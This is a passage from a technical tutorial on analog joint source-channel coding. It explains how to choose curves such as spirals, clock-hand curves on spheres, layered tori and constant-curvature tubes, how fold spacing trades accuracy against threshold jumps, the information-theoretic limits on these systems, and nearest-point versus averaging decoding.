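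A harder test in the same paper uses a curved surface, made by moving a spiral along a straight line. For this surface, the weak-noise part is itself an approximation. Calculation and simulation again agree well at high SNR, which suggests that gentle curvature makes the estimate only slightly less accurate.

The plots for the flat sheets also change slope at the SNR for which the design is best. Above that SNR, weak noise causes most of the error, so ten decibels of extra SNR reduce the error by ten decibels. The theoretical limit for sending two numbers over three coordinates improves by 15 decibels over the same range, so the gap between the design and the limit slowly widens. The sheets are further apart than the weaker noise requires, leaving room that the transmitter could have used to stretch the signal further.

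Below the best SNR, jumps dominate and performance falls away from the limit faster than it does above that SNR, so underestimating the noise does more harm than overestimating it. The running example also shows this. Lowering the noise from σ = 0.05 to 0.04 cuts the error by 42%, while raising it to 0.06 more than triples the error.

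## How to choose a curve and space its folds

A designer has to decide how rare fold jumps should be, work out the fold spacing that makes them that rare, and then make the curve as long as that spacing allows. The choice between curves depends on how much length each can fit at a given spacing.

### From a jump rate to a curve

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the noise level σ and the jump rate p that the application can tolerate. If the noise varies, use the strongest noise the system has to survive.
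2. Set the fold spacing to Δ = 2σ · Q⁻¹(p/K), where K is the number of neighbouring folds and Q⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Q that gives the chance of a jump.
3. Choose a family of curves that suits the source and the number of coordinates.
4. Lengthen the curve until its closest folds are Δ apart.
5. Check the curvature, the ends of the range and the total error.

If we accept one jump in 10,000 transmissions and each fold has two neighbours, Q⁻¹(0.00005) is 3.89 and Δ is about 7.8σ. Reducing the rate a hundredfold, to one jump in a million, requires a spacing of 9.8σ, which is only 26% more.

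At σ = 0.05, the spacing has to be at least 0.389. In the running example, we only have to choose a, the number of turns the fast hand makes. To estimate the spacing for any a, we can record the positions of the two hands as a point in a square. Each hand traces a circle of circumference 4.44, so the square has sides of 4.44 and an area of 19.7. The curve becomes a set of parallel lines on this square, and its length times the spacing equals the area. With a = 11, the curve is 49.1 units long, which gives a spacing of 0.402. The exact distance formula gives 0.397, because a straight line through four-dimensional space is a little shorter than a path along the surface. With a = 12, the exact spacing is 0.365, which is too small. We therefore choose a = 11, which gives about one jump in 14,000 transmissions.

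The curve's radius of curvature is 0.71, more than three times half the fold spacing, so curvature is not a problem. A compass bearing can use the whole closed curve because it has no endpoints. For a temperature, using only 90% of the curve would keep the two extremes at least 0.62 apart but raise the weak-noise error by 23%.

The longer curve, with a = 11, meets the jump target but has a larger mean squared error than the original curve, with a = 10. Its weak-noise error is 1.04 millionths and its jump error is 0.59 millionths, for a total of 1.63 millionths, compared with 1.39 millionths for the original. With a = 9 the total is 1.56 millionths, so a = 10 gives the lowest total of any whole number at this noise level. Its jump rate is one in 74,000.

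Tolerating a jump rate of 0.0001 therefore makes sense if the receiver can detect and discard jumps, for instance because a temperature cannot rise ten degrees in a second. If the goal is to minimize mean squared error, the designer should also try a few curves with higher and lower jump rates than the first.

### A thick rope in a ball

The curve can be pictured as the centre line of a rope with radius Δ/2. The power limit confines the rope to a ball, and the design problem is to pack in as much rope as possible without letting it overlap itself.

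The rope is the same as Floor and Ramstad's tube, so the same two conditions apply. Its folds must be at least two rope radii apart, and its radius cannot exceed the radius of curvature of its centre line. The reason for the second condition becomes clear if we cut the rope into thin discs at right angles to the centre line. The discs crowd together on the inside of a bend and meet at the centre of the circle that best fits the bend. A rope with a larger radius than this circle would have to pass through itself.

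Buvarp, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction*, combine the two conditions in a single measure borrowed from knot theory, the global radius of curvature. Take any three points on the curve and draw the circle through them. The radius of the smallest such circle is the radius of the thickest rope the curve can carry. If the three points lie close together, the circle measures the local bend. If two lie close together on one fold and the third lies straight across on another, the diameter of the circle is the gap between the folds. For calculation they use

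ρ = ‖s(x₁) − s(x₂)‖ / (2|sin φ|),

where φ is the angle between the line joining the two points and the tangent at one of them. A computer then searches for the pair that makes ρ smallest.

The rope also shows why extra coordinates help. In N dimensions, its volume is proportional to its length times the (N − 1)th power of its radius. If we halve the spacing, the ball has room for 2^(N−1) times as much rope (twice as much in two dimensions, eight times in four, and 32 times in six). A simple curve does not use all of this room. In the running example, the rope fills only about 18% of the ball that contains it, and halving the spacing only doubles the length because the curve stays on a two-dimensional surface.

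### Spirals in two dimensions

For two coordinates the usual choice is a two-armed Archimedean spiral. One arm carries the positive values of x and the other carries the negative values, and the arms meet at the origin. Khina, Pettersson and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Rate Control over AWGN Channels via Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding*, use it to send measurements of an unstable system to its controller. In terms of the fold spacing, their spiral is

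s(x) = sign(x) · r · (cos(πr/Δ), sin(πr/Δ)), with r = c|x|.

The constant c sets the power. Each arm moves out by 2Δ per turn, and the other arm runs midway between its turns.

The speed of this curve is c√(1 + (πr/Δ)²), which is low near the centre and high at the edge, so large values of x get much better accuracy than small ones. Replacing |x| with its square root, so that r = c√|x|, corrects this. A strip of width Δ around one arm covers half the disc, so the arm's length out to radius r is about (πr²/2)/Δ. For the length to grow in proportion to |x|, r² has to be proportional to |x|. Liang, Luo and colleagues, in *Bandwidth Compression for a Bivariate Gaussian Source with Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings*, use the same formula with 0.16π² in place of π/2, nearly the same number. Khina and colleagues compared the two versions on a Gaussian source and found that the square root did better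 at high SNR and the plain version did better at low SNR.

Spirals also suit Gaussian sources because of how they allocate power. Floor and Ramstad advise giving the most probable values the signals with the least power. A spiral does this by placing values near zero at its centre, where sending them takes almost no power, whereas a curve on a sphere uses the same power for every value.

If x is uniform, the evened-out spiral covers a disc evenly. With an average energy of 1, the disc has radius √2 and area 6.28, so the spiral's length is about 6.28/Δ. Shannon's winding line fills a square, which has area 6 at the same average energy, so the spiral is only about 5% longer. The spiral's main advantage is that it has no hairpin turns at the edge.

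The spiral bends tightly at the centre, where its radius of curvature is Δ/2π, about a third of the minimum for the rope. A more serious fault is that the nearest fold always belongs to the other arm, so a jump turns a positive number into a negative one of similar size, or the reverse. The error is small for values near zero but can cover most of the range for values near the edge. Khina and colleagues offer a variant in which r grows slightly faster than the angle. This spreads the arms apart towards the edge, where jumps cause the largest errors, and changes overall accuracy only slightly.

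The tolerance that was a little lax for the running example is much too lax here because jumps add so much error. For a uniform source with σ = 0.05 and a total energy of 1, a spacing of 0.389 gives a curve 16 units long and a mean squared error of about 24 millionths, more than half of it from jumps. Widening the spacing to 0.44 shortens the curve to 14 units and lowers the error to about 14 millionths. These figures are rough because each arm makes only about one and a half turns.

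At low SNR, the receiver can matter more than the curve. Buvarp and colleagues compared the spiral with their own two-coordinate code, a circle decoded by a trained neural network, using a uniform source for both. With nearest-point decoding, the spiral did worse than the circle below an SNR of 9 decibels, but with the averaging receiver it did better at every SNR tested.

### Curves on spheres

The running example extends naturally to more coordinates. Add a third hand to the clock that turns a times as fast as the second, then a fourth that turns a times as fast as the third. With m hands the curve has 2m coordinates:

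s(x) = (cos 2πx, sin 2πx, cos 2πax, sin 2πax, …, cos 2πa^(m−1)x, sin 2πa^(m−1)x)/√m.

This family comes from Vaishampayan and Costa's *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control* (2003). They generate it with the equation s′ = As, where A is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. This makes the velocity always perpendicular to s, so the point stays at a fixed distance from the origin. The point also moves at constant speed. The curve looks the same around every point, so one calculation of the spacing holds for the whole curve.

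The curve's length is roughly 2πa^(m−1)/√m, and the spacing between folds is close to (2/√m)·sin(π/a). The receiver uses each hand except the fastest to work out which turn the next hand is on, and each time it can be wrong by one turn in either direction, so there are 2(m − 1) near neighbours. These one-turn slips are about equally likely, but a slip of the slowest hand changes the estimate of x by about 1/a, while a slip of the second-slowest changes it by only about 1/a².

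In six dimensions, with the same energy and noise as before, a tolerated jump rate of 0.0001 would allow a = 8, but slips of the slowest hand would then cause most of the error. With a = 7, the curve is 180 units long, the spacing is 0.50, and the total error is 0.089 millionths, about a sixteenth of the best four-dimensional result.

The next table lists the designs so far. Each has a total energy of 1, a noise level of 0.05 on each coordinate and a uniform source. Errors are mean squared errors in millionths.

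| Curve | Coordinates | Length | Fold spacing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 3.46 | no folds | 208 |
| Circle | 2 | 6.28 | no folds | 63 |
| Spiral, evened out | 2 | 14 | 0.44 | about 14 |
| Two hands, a = 10 | 4 | 44.7 | 0.435 | 1.39 |
| Three hands, a = 7 | 6 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.089 |

Only the circle and the spiral use the same number of coordinates. The curves in the lower rows are more accurate because they use more bandwidth, so their accuracy is not evidence that one family is better designed than another. The circle and the clock curves are also designed for an x that wraps around, like a compass bearing. For a quantity with two ends, they would need a gap between those ends.

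A curve described by three hands of fixed length stays on a three-dimensional surface, because only the three angles vary. Halving the spacing between its folds therefore makes room for about four times the length, compared with 32 times for a curve that can fill a six-dimensional ball.

### Layers of tori

That surface is called a flat torus. It is the set of all positions that hands of given lengths can take. Changing the lengths while keeping the sum of their squares at 1 gives a different torus on the same sphere. Campello and colleagues use many such tori and put a separate curve on each.

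If one torus has hands of lengths b₁, …, b_m and another has c₁, …, c_m, the shortest distance between them is √Σ(bᵢ − cᵢ)², the ordinary distance between the two lists. So to choose the tori, the designer needs to pick lists that are all at least Δ apart. One simple way is to write three unequal lengths in every possible order, which gives six lists and six tori.

The next step is to choose how many times each hand turns. If we cut across the folds on one torus, they appear as dots in a regular pattern. With three hands that turn 1, a and a² times, the dots form a nearly square grid. A hexagonal grid fits about 15% more dots into the same area at the same spacing. Campello and colleagues show how to pick turn numbers that bring the pattern as close to hexagonal as desired.

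Finally, the transmitter divides the range of x among the curves in proportion to their lengths. This keeps the speed the same everywhere, so the weak-noise error is again σ²/L², with L now the total length.

As the spacing shrinks towards zero, the six tori hold six times as much curve as one well-packed torus, so the weak-noise mean squared error falls by a factor of 36. For m hands, the length grows by a factor of m!, the number of ways to order them. Campello and colleagues also prove, without constructing it, that a better choice of tori exists. With that choice, halving the spacing in six dimensions would allow about 16 times the length.

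In simulations of 50,000 samples, a six-torus design outperformed the curve of Vaishampayan and Costa. The comparison was fair because both used six coordinates and a uniform source. The single curve had a = 18, so its hands turned 1, 18 and 324 times. When the hands on the tori turned 1, 2 and 198 times, both systems had the same threshold SNR, and above it the six-torus design's error was about 13 decibels lower, a factor of 20. In a second test, the hands on the tori turned 1, 4 and 34 times. The two systems were then equally accurate in weak noise, but the six-torus design's threshold was 5 decibels lower. With a Gaussian source, the threshold SNR was higher than with a uniform one, but the six-torus design kept part of its advantage.

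With layers, noise can also make the point jump from one torus to another, where the curve represents a different part of the range. Because every curve is closed, each of the six needs its own gap between its two ends.

### Tubes of constant curvature

Vaishampayan and Costa fix the lengths of the hands and adjust how fast they turn. Buvarp and colleagues do the reverse. Their hands turn 1, 2, 3, … times, the slowest distinct whole numbers available, and a computer adjusts the lengths:

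s(x) = (r₁ cos 2πx, r₁ sin 2πx, r₂ cos 4πx, r₂ sin 4πx, …), with r₁² + r₂² + … = 1.

Any such curve bends equally at every point, which gives the family its name. The score to maximise is the share of the surrounding ball that the rope fills. No formula exists for the slope of this score, so a random search adjusts the lengths. At each step, the search shifts all the lengths by a small random amount, measures the score there and at the opposite shift, and moves in the better direction.

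In four dimensions, the search gives hands of length 0.816 and 0.577. The curve is 8.9 units long and its opposite sides are 1.63 apart. Half that distance is 0.816, which is also the radius of curvature. The rope therefore reaches both limits at a radius of 0.816, where it touches itself across the middle and can bend no further. With two equal hands and the same turn numbers, the curve would be 9.9 units long, but its folds would be only 1.41 apart.

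This rope fills about 38% of the ball, twice the share of the running example, but that does not make it a better code in general. Its curve is a fifth as long, so its weak-noise error is about 25 times as large. It is designed for a noisy channel, where the running example would jump constantly. Designers can reasonably use density to choose among ropes of similar thickness, but they need the noise level to decide how thick the rope should be.

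Buvarp and colleagues' method searches for density, but their six-dimensional code does not use the denser of the two curves they report. The turn numbers 1, 2 and 3, which they use, fill 11.2% of the ball, while 1, 3 and 5 fill 12.2%. In odd dimensions they add one straight coordinate, which makes the curve a helix. Those results need caution, because the lengths they list for three dimensions give an energy of 7.65 at the ends of the curve, where their own limit is 1.

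The most useful comparison is in eight dimensions, against a Vaishampayan–Costa curve whose four pairs of coordinates circle 1, 3, 9 and 27 times. The constant-curvature code had a clearly smaller error below an SNR of 17 decibels. By the formulas above, it is 16 units long with folds 1.5 apart, while the Vaishampayan–Costa curve is 90 units long with folds 0.87 apart. The wider spacing should help the constant-curvature code in strong noise, but the longer curve is likely to have the smaller error once the noise is weak enough.

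The location of the crossover is harder to explain. For a compass bearing with nearest-point decoding, the same formulas put it near 9 decibels. The two codes in the test used different decoders and may also have treated the ends differently. Those differences, rather than the curves, probably account for part of the lead between 9 and 17 decibels.

### Letting a computer find the curve

A designer can also do without a formula and search for the mapping directly. Akyol, Rose and Ramstad (2010), in *Optimal Mappings for Joint Source Channel Coding*, treat both the transmitter and the receiver as unknown functions. They minimise

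mean squared error + λ · (average power),

where the constant λ sets the price of power. If the mapping is fixed, the best receiver is the averaging one, and a formula gives it directly. If the receiver is fixed, the calculus of variations, which looks for the best function where ordinary calculus looks for the best number, supplies a condition on the mapping: no small change to it may alter the total at first order. That condition has no direct solution. The program therefore shifts every point of the mapping a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. It then recomputes the receiver and starts again.

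The Archimedean spiral is a good curve for sending a Gaussian number over two coordinates, but not the best one. A mapping developed from it had a smaller error at every SNR tested.

The final mapping need not be the best one either. Each step lowers the total, so the search stops at the first arrangement that no small change can improve. If Shannon's line has five passes and six would be better, the sixth has to grow gradually between two existing ones. At first it crowds its neighbours and adds little length, so the error rises and the algorithm rejects the change. The final number of folds therefore depends heavily on the initial number.

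Channel-optimised quantisers restrict the transmitter to a finite set of channel points. The design algorithm assigns each source value to the point that minimises the expected error, including the effect of channel noise, plus a penalty for power. It then updates the receiver's estimates to match and repeats the two steps. Floor and Ramstad point out that neither these quantisers nor the variational method can guarantee the best mapping.

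One can run the search from many starting curves and keep the best result. Akyol and colleagues also suggest deterministic annealing, which they left for later work. This method starts by spreading each source value over many channel points, then gradually narrows the spread. While the spread is wide, most of the poor stopping places disappear, so the starting curve matters less. In practice, annealing often finds better solutions, but without proof that they are the best.

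This uncertainty affects how to interpret the results. Akyol and colleagues' best two-coordinate mapping fell well short of the theoretical limit, which allows unlimited delay. They could not tell whether every mapping of a single number must fall that far short or whether their search had stopped too early. Buvarp and colleagues trained neural networks as transmitter and receiver together, from thousands of random starts, and none did better than their constant-curvature curve. When they started the networks from that curve, training hardly changed the transmitter. The curve may be very good, or the search may be unable to move away from its starting point.

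Floor and Ramstad note that the optimised mappings found by numerical searches bend less as the SNR falls, and a straight line can do just as well when the SNR is very low.

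## How much accuracy extra dimensions can buy, and why the threshold sharpens

Information theory sets a limit on how accurately any system can send numbers over a noisy channel, and that limit rises steeply with the number of coordinates. To come close to it, a system has to handle many coordinates at once, and its error then rises suddenly at the threshold instead of gradually.

### The limit on accuracy

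The limit follows from comparing how much information an accurate estimate needs with how much the channel can carry.

The rate–distortion function R is the smallest number of bits per source number that can describe the source with a mean squared error of ε. For a Gaussian source with variance σₓ²,

R(ε) = ½ log₂(σₓ²/ε),

so each extra bit divides the mean squared error by four. The capacity C is the largest number of bits per coordinate that the channel can carry with as few errors as we like. For Gaussian noise,

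C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR).

Shannon used a volume argument to show that capacity cannot exceed C. When the number of coordinates N is large, nearly all received points lie in a ball of radius √(N(P + σ²)) around the origin, and nearly all points received from a given signal lie in a ball of radius √(Nσ²) around that signal. The large ball has (1 + SNR)^(N/2) times the volume of a small one, so the receiver can tell at most about that many signals apart. The base-2 logarithm of this number, divided by N, is C.

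A transmitter that uses N coordinates per number can deliver at most NC bits about it. Setting R(ε) equal to NC gives

σₓ²/ε = (1 + SNR)^N.

The left side is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), and no system can achieve an SDR above the value on the right. With two coordinates at an SNR of 20 decibels, the limit is 101² = 10,201, or about 40 decibels. Sending the number twice, as on Shannon's diagonal, doubles the effective SNR to 200, so the SDR is 201, or about 23 decibels. The typical error is 7% of the source's standard deviation with repetition and 1% at the limit.

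With one coordinate, a system can reach the limit without folding. The transmitter scales the Gaussian number to the permitted power, and the receiver multiplies the received value by P/(P + σ²) before undoing the scaling. The SDR is then exactly 1 + SNR.

The limit ignores delay, as *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) points out. A system can approach it by collecting a long block of numbers, compressing the block into bits and protecting the bits with an error-correcting code. A mapping that sends each Gaussian number separately over two or more coordinates always falls short of the limit. Kleiner and Rimoldi (2010) credit this result to Ingber and colleagues in *A Tight Bound on the Performance of a Minimal-Delay Joint Source-Channel Coding*. When Maddah-Ali and Mohajer (2024) took up the problem in *Few-Shot Channel-Agnostic Analog Coding*, it was still unknown how close the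 best such mapping could get.

For a source spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean squared error with N coordinates is at least 0.0585/(1 + SNR)^N. At σ = 0.05 and a total energy of 1, the error is about ten times this limit for the spiral, which has two coordinates, about 2,500 times for the running example, which has four, and about 150,000 times for the clock with three hands, which has six.

### Redesigned curves and fixed curves

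The volume of the tube around a curve shows how fast the error can fall as the channel improves. Let the tube have radius kσ, where a larger k makes jumps rarer. For a curve of length L, the tube's volume is proportional to L(kσ)^(N−1), and the ball that has to hold it has a volume proportional to P^(N/2). The greatest possible length is therefore proportional to

P^(N/2) / (kσ)^(N−1),

and the weak-noise error σ²/L² is then proportional to

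k^(2(N−1)) · SNR^(−N).

If k stays the same, the error falls as the Nth power of SNR, just as the limit does. Suppose the SNR in a two-coordinate system rises by 20 decibels, which makes σ ten times smaller. A designer can then put the spiral's arms ten times closer together and make the curve ten times longer. The mean squared error falls by a factor of 10,000. With the old spiral it would fall only by a factor of 100, because L would stay the same.

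The clock curves fall so far short of the limit because they improve more slowly than their number of coordinates suggests. The running example stays on a two-dimensional surface, so its family improves roughly as SNR², not SNR⁴. Taherzadeh and Khandani (2008), in *Robust Joint Source-Channel Coding for Delay-Limited Applications*, also observe that these curves need 2N coordinates to match the scaling of a simpler scheme that uses N.

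### A bound that no receiver can beat

Kleiner and Rimoldi use a bound due to Jacob Ziv that, unlike the Cramér–Rao bound, covers biased receivers and takes account of folds. Suppose the transmitter sends either x or x + d, with equal probability, and we decide between them by seeing which is closer to the receiver's estimate. If the two points on the curve are a distance D(d) apart, no receiver can make this decision with an error probability below Q(D(d)/2σ). Each wrong decision means that the estimate was off by at least d/2. For the running example, averaging over x gives

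mean squared error ≥ (d/2)² · Q(D(d)/2σ)

for any choice of d.

A very small d gives a lower bound on the error when noise is weak. D(d) is then at most v·d, and the best choice of d gives a bound of about σ²/(6v²). The same reasoning applies to any fixed smooth curve, so at high SNR its error can fall no faster than 1/SNR, whatever the receiver.

Setting d to 0.0991, the difference between neighbouring folds, gives a lower bound on the jump error equal to one eighth of the jump term. The larger of the two bounds is 0.21 millionths at σ = 0.05 and 36 millionths at σ = 0.1. That is an increase of about 175 times, while the Cramér–Rao bound rises only fourfold. So no receiver can remove the threshold from this curve, not even one that averages over all values of x.

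### The price of keeping jumps rare

A designer cannot in fact keep k the same as the SNR rises. The chance of a jump would then stay constant while the weak-noise error shrank, so jumps would eventually cause nearly all the error. For the two to fall together, exp(−k²/2) must shrink as a power of SNR, so k² must grow in proportion to ln SNR. Putting this into the tube formula gives an error proportional to

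SNR^(−N) · (ln SNR)^(N−1).

The extra factor grows slowly. With two coordinates, raising the SNR from 20 to 40 decibels doubles ln SNR, so the error falls by 37 decibels instead of 40. With four coordinates, it falls by 71 decibels instead of 80.

Kleiner and Rimoldi proved that this is the exact rate for a scheme from *Asymptotically Optimal Joint Source-Channel Coding with Minimal Delay* (2009). The transmitter rounds x to a grid and sends the rounded value on the first coordinate. It then magnifies the rounding error by β, rounds again and sends the result on the second coordinate. It continues until the last coordinate, which carries the final rounding error unrounded.

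The final rounding error has by then grown by a factor of β^(N−1), so noise on the last coordinate does little harm. If β could grow as fast as 1/σ, the error would fall exactly as SNR^(−N). But a larger β makes the grid finer, and β² must stay below SNR by a factor of about ln SNR to keep the receiver from choosing the wrong grid point. Neither a different grid nor a better receiver can improve on the resulting rate. In 2010 it was an open question whether any other scheme that sends one number at a time could improve on it.

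### Why long blocks do better

A transmitter can also group M numbers into a block and map the block to N coordinates. The curve then becomes an M-dimensional surface, and its folds are parts that lie close together but represent quite different blocks.

Long blocks help because the length of the noise becomes predictable. In N dimensions the typical length is √N·σ, and it varies by about 7% when N is 100 and by 0.7% when N is 10,000. The second column of the table shows the radius, relative to the typical noise length, of a ball that noise leaves only once in 10,000 transmissions. The third column shows how often noise leaves the same ball after σ rises by 5%.

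| Dimensions | Radius of ball / typical noise length | Escapes after σ rises by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1 in 580 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 999 in 1,000 |

To guard against rare large errors, the ball has to be three times as large as typical noise in two dimensions, but only 3% larger than typical noise in 10,000 dimensions. The designer can use the saved space to pack the folds closer together and stretch the surface further. Floor and Ramstad compare mapping one number to two coordinates with mapping two numbers to four. Both mappings use the same bandwidth per number, but the second can have closer folds for the same jump rate. Linear mappings gain nothing from longer blocks because they have no folds.

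The third column shows why, as Shannon remarked, the threshold becomes very sharp as a system approaches the ideal. A system close to the limit has no spare room around its signals, so in many dimensions a slight rise in noise moves nearly every received point outside its ball. In two dimensions, the same rise only about doubles the small chance that a point lands outside.

Floor and Ramstad extended the tube argument to blocks. The stretched source fills an M-dimensional ball of radius ρ, and the sideways noise fills a ball in the remaining N − M dimensions. The product of their volumes cannot exceed the volume of the N-dimensional ball that holds the received points. Floor and Ramstad solved for the largest possible ρ, which gives the smallest weak-noise error. As M and N grow with the ratio r = N/M fixed, the constants in the volume formulas cancel and the SDR approaches (1 + SNR)^r, the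 theoretical limit.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The surface is nearly flat on the scale of the noise.
- It stretches the source equally in every direction.
- Its folds are more than twice the length of the sideways noise apart.
- It fills the available space as densely as possible.

The noise length concentrates by the law of large numbers, and the volume calculation gives the error for a surface that meets all four conditions, but Floor and Ramstad did not prove that such surfaces exist. They drew two-dimensional candidates and left open whether anyone could construct similar surfaces in higher dimensions. Their earlier conference paper, *Optimality of Dimension Expanding Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings*, had claimed without this reservation that the mappings can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

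Taken literally, the last two conditions also conflict. In a cross-section through a stack of parallel sheets, the regions of sideways noise are solid balls. In many dimensions, such balls leave almost all of the space empty however we arrange them, unless they overlap. A complete proof would have to let these regions overlap in places that noise rarely reaches. Shannon did this for digital signals. He chose the signal points at random and showed that, on average, the received point is very unlikely to lie closer to another signal point than to the one sent. Digital systems with unlimited delay can therefore approach the limit, but Floor and Ramstad's argument does not prove that continuous surfaces can.

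### The threshold as a phase transition

A threshold can also become sharp when the transmitter sends only one number, provided the number of coordinates grows fast enough. Merhav showed this in his 2010 study of pulse-position modulation. The transmitter has power P and sends one pulse during an interval of length T, so the pulse has energy PT. The receiver picks the position where a pulse would best fit the received wave. The pulse gets narrower as T grows, so the number of distinct positions grows as e^(RT), where the designer chooses the rate R.

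The true position scores about PT. Every other position gets a random score from the noise, with mean zero and standard deviation √(N₀PT/2), where N₀ measures the strength of the noise. A single wrong position has little chance of scoring as high as PT, but there are a great many of them. The highest of m independent Gaussian scores is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. With m = e^(RT), the best wrong position scores about T√(N₀PR). The true position wins when PT is larger than this, which means

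R < P/N₀.

The right side is the capacity C of a channel with unlimited bandwidth, measured in nats. The gap between the true score and the best wrong score grows in proportion to T, while random variation in the true score grows only as √T. Over a long interval, the receiver is therefore almost always right if R is slightly below C and almost always wrong if R is slightly above it.

Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition, like the freezing of water. Merhav compared the receiver to the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida devised in the early 1980s to describe disordered magnetic materials. The model has an enormous number of possible states, each with a random energy. When warm, the system spreads over a vast number of ordinary states, but below a critical temperature it freezes into the few states with the lowest energy.

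In the comparison, each pulse position is a state, and a high score corresponds to a low energy. The true position is one extra state with an unusually low energy. Temperature describes how evenly a receiver spreads its probability over the positions. A receiver that picks the position with the highest score is at temperature zero, while one that uses the correct probabilities is at a temperature that depends on the noise.

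Three phases are possible. In the ordered phase, nearly all the probability lies around the true position. In the frozen phase, it lies on relatively few wrong positions, and in the disordered phase, it is scattered over exponentially many. As R passes C, the highest-score receiver goes from ordered to frozen and the receiver with the correct probabilities goes from ordered to disordered, so averaging does not move this threshold either.

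If the bandwidth stays fixed, the number of positions grows only in proportion to T. There are then too few wrong positions to produce a sharp threshold, so the chance of a jump changes gradually with the noise, as in the running example.

A threshold in estimating one quantity can cause a threshold in estimating another. Estimating the height of a pulse at a known position is a linear problem and has no threshold, but when the receiver must estimate both height and position, an error in locating the pulse also makes the height estimate wrong. Merhav found five phases in that case. When the position estimate fails, it can fall anywhere in the range, but the height estimate converges to a definite wrong value.

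Jumps can also cause most of the mean squared error while they are still rare. In Merhav's system, the error falls as e^(−2RT) when R is below C/6. Between C/6 and C, jumps still become rarer as T grows, but they cause most of the error. Setting R = C/6 gives the lowest mean squared error, about e^(−CT/3), whereas the information limit is e^(−2CT).

Merhav also tested the Weiss–Weinstein bound, a lower bound on error meant to capture thresholds. It correctly gives e^(−2RT) at low rates, but it stays at e^(−CT/2) for rates from C/4 upwards, so it does not show the complete breakdown at C.

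### Trading accuracy against jumps

A designer who can tolerate rare jumps need not stop at C/6. In *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Estimation Performance and Outage Exponents in Nonlinear Modulation*, Merhav (2018) fixed the acceptable probability of a jump and asked how small the weak-noise error could be.

Let the chance of a jump over N coordinates be at most e^(−λN), where a larger λ is a stricter demand. The tube around the curve then needs a radius of σ√(N(1 + w)), where w is the solution of

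w − ln(1 + w) = 2λ.

A wider tube leaves room for less curve. At high SNR and over many coordinates, the smallest possible weak-noise error is roughly

((1 + w)/SNR)^N.

With 100 coordinates, setting w = 0.5 limits jumps to about one in 110 transmissions and reduces accuracy as much as losing 1.8 decibels of SNR would. Raising w to 1 limits jumps to about one in 5 million and reduces accuracy as much as losing 3 decibels would.

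Wozencraft and Jacobs had already used the tube argument informally in their 1965 textbook, for smooth curves and nearest-point decoding. Merhav turned it into a lower bound that holds for any receiver and for a wide class of transmitters, including some whose signals jump as x changes.

The bound is also attainable when w is at most 1. The transmitter rounds x to one of many values and sends the corresponding point of a lattice, a regular grid in N dimensions. In the best lattices, the region closest to each point becomes nearly spherical as N grows, which suits Gaussian noise. The weak-noise error is then just the rounding error. Under stricter limits on jumps, this scheme falls short of the bound.

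*Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Performance and Probability of Anomaly in Parameter Estimation* applies the bound to transmitters that use chaotic sequences. In the simplest case, the transmitter multiplies x by a whole number r, keeps the fractional part and repeats. With r = 10 and x = 0.7316, it sends 0.316, then 0.16, then 0.6, each shifted and scaled to meet the power limit. Every step multiplies a small difference in x by r, so the pieces of the signal curve have total length about r^N.

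These signals fill a cube, although the power limit would allow a ball of greater volume. The wasted space has the same effect as losing about 1.5 decibels of SNR. At an SNR of 20 decibels, it lowers the upper limit on r from about 10 to 8.4, so r can be at most 8 if jumps are to stay rare over many coordinates. Successive values are also correlated, which wastes more of the space.

Sending the digits (7, 3, 1, 6) works better than sending the fractional parts, even though each digit is only a rounded version of the fraction it comes from. A long string of digits still determines x closely, and the transmitter can choose which signal level represents each digit. If the levels follow a nearly Gaussian distribution and a random table assigns a starting value to each rounded x, the digit strings act as a good random code. Over many coordinates, this scheme comes as close as we like to the general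 bound, provided we require only that the chance of a jump tends to zero, at any rate.

### Which systems have a threshold

Some systems have no threshold. With repetition, the SDR is 1 + N·SNR at every noise level. The plain circle is non-linear, but its error also grows gradually. In 2010, Merhav described the threshold as inherent in any non-linear system with limited power and a wide band, which is too broad if it includes curves as simple as the circle. Shannon claimed it only for systems that try to make full use of the wider band. His claim holds for smooth curves because they must be long to be highly accurate. Under a power limit, that length either brings folds close together or, as in pulse-position modulation, creates so many distant alternatives that, with enough noise, the receiver mistakes one of them for the correct point.

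A non-smooth mapping can use the extra dimensions without having a single threshold. Taherzadeh and Khandani write x in binary and assign its digits to the coordinates in turn. With two coordinates, the first gets the odd-numbered digits and the second gets the even-numbered ones. They then read each coordinate's digits as a number in a base α slightly larger than 2, which leaves gaps between the possible values. Noise smaller than a gap cannot change the digits that the gap separates. As the noise grows, the receiver loses the least significant digits first, so accuracy falls gradually.

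With two coordinates and α = 3, the error falls roughly as 1/SNR^1.26. With α = 2.1 the exponent is 1.87, but the narrower gaps make the mapping worse at low SNR. Taherzadeh and Khandani constructed a single mapping with the full exponent N, although its distance in decibels from the limit grows without bound.

Maddah-Ali and Mohajer reduced that distance by using bases that increase from one group of digits to the next and leaving the lowest and highest digit values unused on each coordinate. They proved that the error of this one mapping is at most about a constant times SNR^(−N) · (log₂ SNR)^(10N). Even if the constant is 1, the logarithmic factor outweighs the gain from SNR until the SNR reaches about 177 decibels. The bound is therefore useful only at extremely high SNR, not at 20 or 30 decibels.

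## How to decode, and what to do when the noise level is unknown

Nearest-point decoding always returns a value from an actual fold and does not require the noise level. The averaging receiver has a smaller mean squared error, but when the received point is near the midline between two folds, it returns a value that lies on neither fold.

### The nearest point or the average

The averaging receiver outputs the posterior mean, which weights every value of x by its probability given the received point y:

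x̂ = ∫ x f(x) exp(−‖y − s(x)‖²/2σ²) dx / ∫ f(x) exp(−‖y − s(x)‖²/2σ²) dx,

where f is the density of the source. For any estimate c, the expected squared error given y is the variance of x given y, plus the squared distance from c to the posterior mean. The receiver controls only the second part, which is zero when c is the posterior mean.

If the received point in the running example at σ = 0.1 lies exactly midway between the curve points at x = 0 and x = 0.0991, the closest point on the next fold, the two folds are equally probable and the posterior mean is 0.0496. At that value the fast hand points the opposite way, and the curve is 1.41 from the received point, or 14 times σ. This makes 0.0496 about 10⁴² times less likely than either fold.

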